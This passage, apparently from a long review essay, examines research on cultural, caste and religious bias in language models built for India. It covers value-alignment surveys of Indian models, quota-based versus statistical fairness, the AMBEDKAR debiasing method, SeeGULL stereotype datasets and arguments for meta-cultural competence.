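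More data about small towns and smaller languages should therefore reduce some of these errors, but it won't fix a model that fails to use what it has learned. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that a system could ask the user for details, decline, or offer several versions. The main study's prompts named only a place, so its results don't show how the models portray Dalits or religious minorities.

### Indian models and Indian opinion

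Companies and universities in India have built their own models, often by fine-tuning a foreign one (training it further on a smaller set of new examples). In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones to test whether the Indian models are closer to Indian values and customs.

To measure values, they chose 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They measured how similar a model's answers were to those of Indian respondents and subtracted the similarity to American respondents. Dividing the result by the distance between the two countries gives a scale from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, made by the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, scored about −0.22, closer to the American end than Mistral 3.1, the French model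 it is based on.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In the survey, 30% of Indians answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Many people would prefer that answer, so differing from Indian opinion is not always a fault. The test also does not show which Indian values a model should follow.

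Questions about customs don't have this difficulty because they have correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the global models they were based on, using 46 questions about India. Accuracy fell from 57% to 45% for Gajendra, from 57% to 52% for Airavata and from 81% to 79% for Sarvam-M. It rose from 50% to 53% for Aryabhatta. The changes for Sarvam-M and Aryabhatta each amount to about one question.

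The drop was larger on 29 scenarios about Indian etiquette, such as whether a dinner guest may pass the salt with only the left hand. Mistral judged 61% correctly and Sarvam-M 35%. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at following instructions in general, which may explain Gajendra's losses, since Gajendra also did worse on questions about the United States. This explains Sarvam-M's result less well, because its score on American etiquette rose by four points.

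The team also asked 115 Indians to write short essays, most of them with automatic suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. In essays about a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, its first suggestions were all Indian, but it still described them in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

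Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data explains these results. Several of the Indian models were trained on English examples machine-translated into Hindi, and the amount of original Indian text was tiny compared with the mostly Western text used to train the global models. *BhashaSutra* notes that a significant share of Indian-language datasets are also translated and may miss local meaning. If this explanation is right, the results are evidence against using translation as a shortcut, which Dave and co-authors also reject, but not against Indian data itself.

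Even training a model on text originally written in a local language may not remove Western bias. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained only on Arabic were still biased toward Western names, foods and other items. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-leaning of the text collections the researchers examined.

### Evidence that local training helps

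The results in *Inspect India Evals* are more encouraging. Sarvam-M scored 60% on questions about Indian law, history, health, farming and state government, while four general-purpose open models scored between 10% and 30%. The dataset has 300 questions, but every reported score is a multiple of ten, so the researchers probably used far fewer. They also did not test Mistral 3.1, the model Sarvam-M was built from, so part of Sarvam-M's lead may come from that model.

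*VIRAASAT* (Surana, Maji and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the right kind of training can work. Its 3,218 questions each require two steps. One asks for a fried bread from the state where people celebrate the festival Baha Parab, so the model must first identify the state as Jharkhand and then name the bread, dhooska. Models still struggled after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, because facts like these are rare in their original training data. Training them instead to look up each item step by step in a structured collection of facts improved performance by up to 20% over ordinary fine-tuning.

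The training and test questions came from the same collection of about 700 cultural items, so it is unclear how far the gain extends to other facts. Like the Inspect India results, the gain concerns knowledge, and a model could answer every question about Jharkhand correctly and still write about its people with contempt.

Developers are also producing better training data. *Pragyaan* (2025) describes 22,500 examples for teaching models to follow instructions and 100,000 for teaching them which of several answers people prefer. People made these by revising AI-written examples in ten Indian languages, and cultural grounding was one of the aims.

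India's newest models also differ from most of those in *Fluent but Foreign*. Sarvam now trains its models from scratch in India, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* Training from scratch gives a company control over the whole mix of text, which fine-tuning does not. According to Sarvam AI, its 30B and 105B models beat much larger ones on Indian-language benchmarks. The company has also released an upgraded 105B model, as Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

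It is hard to tell whether this has made the models more Indian in any deeper sense. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers report results on different tests, which makes their models hard to compare. The tests it lists cover language skills, cultural knowledge and users' preferences, but not caste or religious bias.

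## Indian ideas of justice and fairness research beyond the West

A test can show that a model treats Dalits and Brahmins differently, but someone still has to decide how it should treat them, which is the subject of the fourth premise. Bhatt and colleagues warn that an imported standard of fairness risks "value imposition", and they want corrections made in India to fit Indian values, norms and law, including the reservation system.

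Ideas of fairness seem to vary between countries. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study of children in seven countries, including India, Canada and the United States. In all seven, children came to dislike getting less than another child, but a dislike of getting more was more common in the West. Such findings give developers a reason to state their standard of fairness openly and defend it to the people it affects, though they can't show whose idea of fairness is right.

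### Reservations and two standard measures

Reservations set aside a fixed share of places for disadvantaged groups, at national and state level. They began with Dalits and Adivasis and later expanded to other disadvantaged castes, women, disabled people and religious minorities. Sambasivan and colleagues put the quotas at 30% to 80%, depending on the policy. Both papers call reservations a form of restorative justice because they are meant to make up for centuries of exclusion. Nearly all the experts in the interview study brought them up as a way to make algorithms fair.

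Fairness researchers more often use statistical measures. A procedure is fair under equal selection rates if it accepts the same share of applicants from every group, and under equal opportunity if it accepts the same share of *qualified* applicants from every group. Sambasivan and colleagues trace equal opportunity to American law and philosophy.

An invented example shows how these differ from a quota. A college has 20 places and 100 applicants, and it admits only qualified people. Group A has 20 applicants, 6 of whom are qualified, and group B has 80, of whom 54 are. The quota reserves 15% of the places, or three, for A, and A wins none of the other 17.

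| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Share of all applicants admitted (A, B) | Share of qualified applicants admitted (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 4 | 16 | 20%, 20% | 67%, 30% |
| Equal opportunity | 2 | 18 | 10%, 23% | 33%, 33% |
| 15% quota | 3 | 17 | 15%, 21% | 50%, 31% |

An auditor would report that the quota is biased against A if they checked selection rates, but against B if they checked equal opportunity. Software that adjusted the admissions list to achieve equal opportunity would take away one of the three places that the quota guarantees to A. Dave and co-authors worry about this kind of conflict with Indian law.

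The rules differ because equal opportunity takes the number of qualified applicants as given. In the example, 30% of A's applicants are qualified, compared with 68% of B's. If worse schools caused that gap, equal opportunity would carry it over into admissions. A quota prevents this by fixing A's share in advance, but it gives qualified applicants from B a 31% chance of a place, compared with 50% for those from A. Supporters of reservations accept this disadvantage to B's applicants as part of repairing past harm.

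A college can also use a quota and a statistical measure together. It might fill its reserved places correctly but still discriminate against A in the open ones, and a check on qualified applicants could reveal this. Quotas are not unique to India. Sambasivan and colleagues mention American quotas for Black workers during the New Deal, although the US Supreme Court has since banned various kinds of quotas.

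Real admissions are harder to model than this example. Indian undergraduate admissions match students to hundreds of programmes using test scores, ranked preferences and several quotas. Economists have studied such matching problems, but Sambasivan and colleagues found little research on them at the main fairness conference.

### What a quota could mean for a chatbot

Bhatt and colleagues write that fairness measures for language technology should conform to reservations, India's quotas for disadvantaged groups in areas such as college admissions and government jobs. A chatbot that answers questions does not allocate places of this kind, and they give no method for applying a quota to text.

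Other research has the same gap. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024. All of them dealt only with representational harm, such as stereotyping a group, and not with allocational harm, such as denying its members jobs or loans, whereas reservations deal with allocation.

The simplest case is a language model that helps allocate something, for example by ranking job applications. The employer can apply the quota to the final list, as it would to one that a person drew up.

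Advice is more difficult because a good answer can depend on caste. A Dalit student who asks about college admissions needs to hear about reserved places, while a Brahmin student who asks the same question may not. The word-swap test assumes that a person's group should make no difference, which conflicts with the idea behind reservations. Dave and co-authors do not discuss this tension between their tests and their view of justice.

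Developers could also set caste quotas for characters in AI-written stories, since GPT-4 Turbo overrepresented the General castes in its own. A target of 17% Dalit characters would correct their share, but a model could meet it and still stereotype Dalits, for example by making them all sanitation workers.

A quota makes more sense for the people who build and test the models, because organisations allocate annotation jobs, research posts and places in surveys. Few Scheduled Caste respondents took part in the SPICE survey, and the 2022 team's annotators may have known too little to judge caste stereotypes. Reserving some of these jobs and places for Dalits would address both problems, though neither paper proposes it.

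### A method named after Ambedkar

In *AMBEDKAR*, Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025) tried to apply India's constitution directly to a model's output. They named their method after B. R. Ambedkar, the constitution's chief architect, and took the method's values from Articles 14 to 17, which cover equality and discrimination.

The method uses two models. A small one proposes several likely next words. A second model, the verifier, has studied 10,000 questions and answers about the four articles. It estimates how probable each word is after the original prompt and after an altered prompt that reverses a key term, for example by replacing "violent" with "peaceful". In the general formula, each candidate word *y* gets the score

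log P(y | x) − α · D(x, x′, y)

where P is the word's probability after the original prompt x, D measures how much the probabilities shift under the altered prompt x′, and α sets how much that shift counts. In practice, the system takes the most likely candidates and picks the one with the smallest shift. The small model needs no retraining, and the check adds about 6% to the time needed for each word.

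To measure bias, the team hid the names of castes and religions in sentences from Indian news and asked models to fill them in. The bias score is the percentage of names that a model gets right. The method lowered the average score for religion by 18 to 26 percentage points and the score for caste by 15 to 23 points, depending on which models the team paired. Much of the reduction did not depend on the constitution. With a verifier not trained on it, the religion score fell from 75% to 37%, and training the verifier on the constitution lowered the score further to 24%.

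The score is also a doubtful measure of fairness. One sample sentence describes a community in Uttar Pradesh protesting against cuts to job quotas. A model that correctly fills in "Dalit" counts as 100% biased, and one that wrongly fills in "Muslim" counts as 0% biased. But "Dalit" is a reasonable guess for anyone who knows how these quotas work. By the same rule, a model that wrongly inserted "Muslim" into a report about terrorism would count as unbiased.

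Another example concerns an election candidate who feels discriminated against. In the small model's output, a Dalit candidate faces discrimination. The AMBEDKAR version was "personal identity can influence public engagement in various ways", which removes the stereotype but also the candidate's caste and complaint.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put only part of the constitution into practice. Their method rewards text that stays the same whatever the group, but the constitution's reservations depend on knowing which group a person belongs to. Researchers who take values from an Indian source therefore still have to decide what those values require.

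### Whose values, and who chooses them

Caste hierarchy is an Indian norm, and far older than the constitution. Sambasivan and colleagues list purity among the moral values that Western researchers may overlook, yet people have long used ideas of purity to justify untouchability. An instruction to respect Indian values could therefore support either caste hierarchy or Ambedkar's opposition to it.

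Dave and co-authors side with Ambedkar, citing his *Annihilation of Caste* and treating reservations as the established Indian approach to justice. This choice is reasonable, but they cannot justify it by saying the tradition is Indian, because the caste system is Indian too. They could argue that the constitution has democratic authority, or that the people whom caste harms most should have the greatest say, but their paper does not develop either argument.

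The best available reply comes from Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*. Dev and Prabhakaran have often written with Dave, who did not work on this paper. They and their colleagues warn that tests rewarding obedience to dominant norms may reinforce "an oppressive status quo". They propose writing the norms down so that developers can follow the desirable ones and deliberately override the harmful ones.

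This would stop a model from endorsing untouchability just because it is traditional. However, it leaves the decision to developers, who may work for a foreign company, and the fourth premise began as an objection to outsiders making such choices. Public opinion would be an unsafe substitute, because the survey behind *Fluent but Foreign* found support for military rule. The constitution would be a better standard, because Indian institutions interpret it and can amend it.

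Giving the choice to Indian developers would not resolve the problem either. The experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged classes and castes. One computer scientist called them "incredibly entitled, Brahmin, certainly male". These descriptions are impressions, not a count of the workforce. The five researchers also acknowledged that they all came from privileged class or caste positions.

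Their interviews include a case in which local knowledge could cause harm. Some Indian apps let people mark places as unsafe for women, and police can use the resulting scores. Several experts feared that the apps' mostly middle-class users were marking Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could bring heavier policing there. The data and the users were Indian, but the people living in those areas had little say. For many systems, it would therefore be more useful to ask who speaks for the people each system affects than the broader question of who speaks for India.

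### The "window dressing" objection

Sambasivan and colleagues warn of "window dressing" because adapting a model's outputs does not bring its makers closer to oppressed communities. For example, the makers of a facial recognition service used by police stations in eight Indian states adapted a Western model by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. In some cities, employers made Dalit sanitation workers wear trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS, and some women avoided using the toilet for fear of the camera. Making the tracker equally accurate for every caste would not solve their problem.

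Sambasivan and colleagues argue that researchers should adapt data and models to India, and that communities should help to identify problems, say what they consider fair and design the systems. They also argue that India needs journalists, activists, courts and independent researchers who can inspect AI systems and hold their makers to account.

Dave's papers contribute most to the first remedy, with word lists, stereotype collections and tests. They contribute less to the second. SPICE and TALES drew on local knowledge, but researchers chose the problems and designed the studies. Bhatt and colleagues' agenda has no section on journalists, courts or ways to complain.

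In their defence, a few language researchers cannot create an independent press, and their public datasets let outsiders check a company's claims. But these checks matter only if someone acts on them. Bhatt and colleagues measured bias without testing a way to reduce it, as did about 70% of the papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed.

### From India to a worldwide list of stereotypes

Dave and colleagues have since applied the argument to many other countries. For *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) gave language models a few known stereotypes and asked for more, which produced about 81,000 candidates. They selected the most distinctive, and three annotators living in the relevant region judged each one. The resulting English dataset has 7,750 stereotypes about 179 groups, mostly nationalities, along with others about the states of India and the US.

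The team also asked people from each region who lived in North America. All three annotators living in North America recognised (Indian, smell bad) as a stereotype, but none of the three living in South Asia did. A test written by people abroad can therefore contain prejudices that are common there but unfamiliar in India.

Jha and colleagues compared SeeGULL with two established Western tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They measured how often a model treated a stereotyped trait as proof of someone's nationality. The model ELECTRA made this mistake on 21.5% of the SeeGULL items, about 10% of the items from each older test, and 3.5% of randomly matched items. The low rate on the random items, which serve as a baseline, shows that the model was not making mistakes everywhere.

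The pattern was different for South Asia. ELECTRA's rate was 11.8% with SeeGULL, 12.9% with StereoSet and 30.0% with CrowS-Pairs. XLNet's results followed the same order, though a third model, ELMo, made far more mistakes on SeeGULL. The older tests could evidently detect prejudice against South Asian nationalities. This does not help with prejudice among Indians, the main concern of the 2022 paper.

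*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), which Dave also co-authored, extended the method to 20 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The dataset has 25,861 stereotypes and used annotators in 23 countries. Stereotypes could differ between countries that share a language. Of 1,138 pairs judged in both Portugal and Brazil, at least two of the three annotators recognised 45% in Portugal and 75% in Brazil.

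The team then asked four models questions that invited a stereotyped answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave one 43.0% of the time in the original languages and 33.6% of the time when asked the same questions in English. PaLM 2 and Mixtral also gave stereotyped answers more often in the original languages, while Gemini Pro gave them slightly less often. Newer models may behave differently, but the results support the warning against testing only in English.

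Neither dataset covers caste or religion, which Bhutani and colleagues left out to make reliable data easier to collect at scale. Both rely on language models to suggest stereotypes, so groups that appear rarely in the models' training text may be missing. Jha and colleagues say their method does not replace working directly with communities.

Researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions about their own societies. According to Gamboa and colleagues, teams in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality. A Chinese team added household registration, and a Korean one added family structure and marital status. These cases support the first premise, that axes of disadvantage vary between societies. They also complicate the contrast between the West and everywhere else, as does the mix of languages in the tests reviewed. Chinese was the most common, ahead of Spanish,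 French and German, while Bengali had fewer than ten tests.

### A general skill instead of local lists

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, doubt that adding cultures one at a time can work. They adapt a well-known thought experiment in which an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that pairs of friends send, without understanding them. When a new pair arrives with different habits and memories, the imitation fails. Studying more pairs only postpones the next failure, because another pair can always arrive.

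They argue that an AI system should instead notice when it is dealing with an unfamiliar culture, admit what it does not know and learn quickly from the user. India is good evidence for this view, because even a nationwide Indian list may fail in Goa, as the *AmchiBias* results suggested, and no research team can write a test for every community.

Saha and colleagues also suggest a way to measure part of this skill. A model should be unsure which side of the road people drive on if the question names no country, and more certain once it does. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. In a small trial with 25 questions, naming India made Llama 3.1 8B more certain only 48% of the time. The figure was the same for the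 United States and 24% for Iran.

Even this trial used a dataset of customs in five countries, because someone has to know which customs vary before testing whether a model can identify the variation. Saha and colleagues also say they deal mainly with facts, not values. A model that can identify differences in marriage customs still needs a standard for responding to a family that refuses a Dalit son-in-law.

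Dave and co-authors published their papers on re-contextualization and SeeGULL before this critique appeared, and those papers do not answer it. The 2026 framework by Dev and colleagues partly combines the two approaches. It calls for models to detect when a question depends on culture, such as whether it is polite to leave food on a plate, and to work out which culture is relevant. It also calls for a large store of local knowledge.

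Asking the user works well for table manners but less well for caste, which many people have good reason to hide. General instructions also have limits, since those in the *ImplicitBBQ* tests left substantial caste bias. The researchers could detect this bias only because they had included questions about caste in India.
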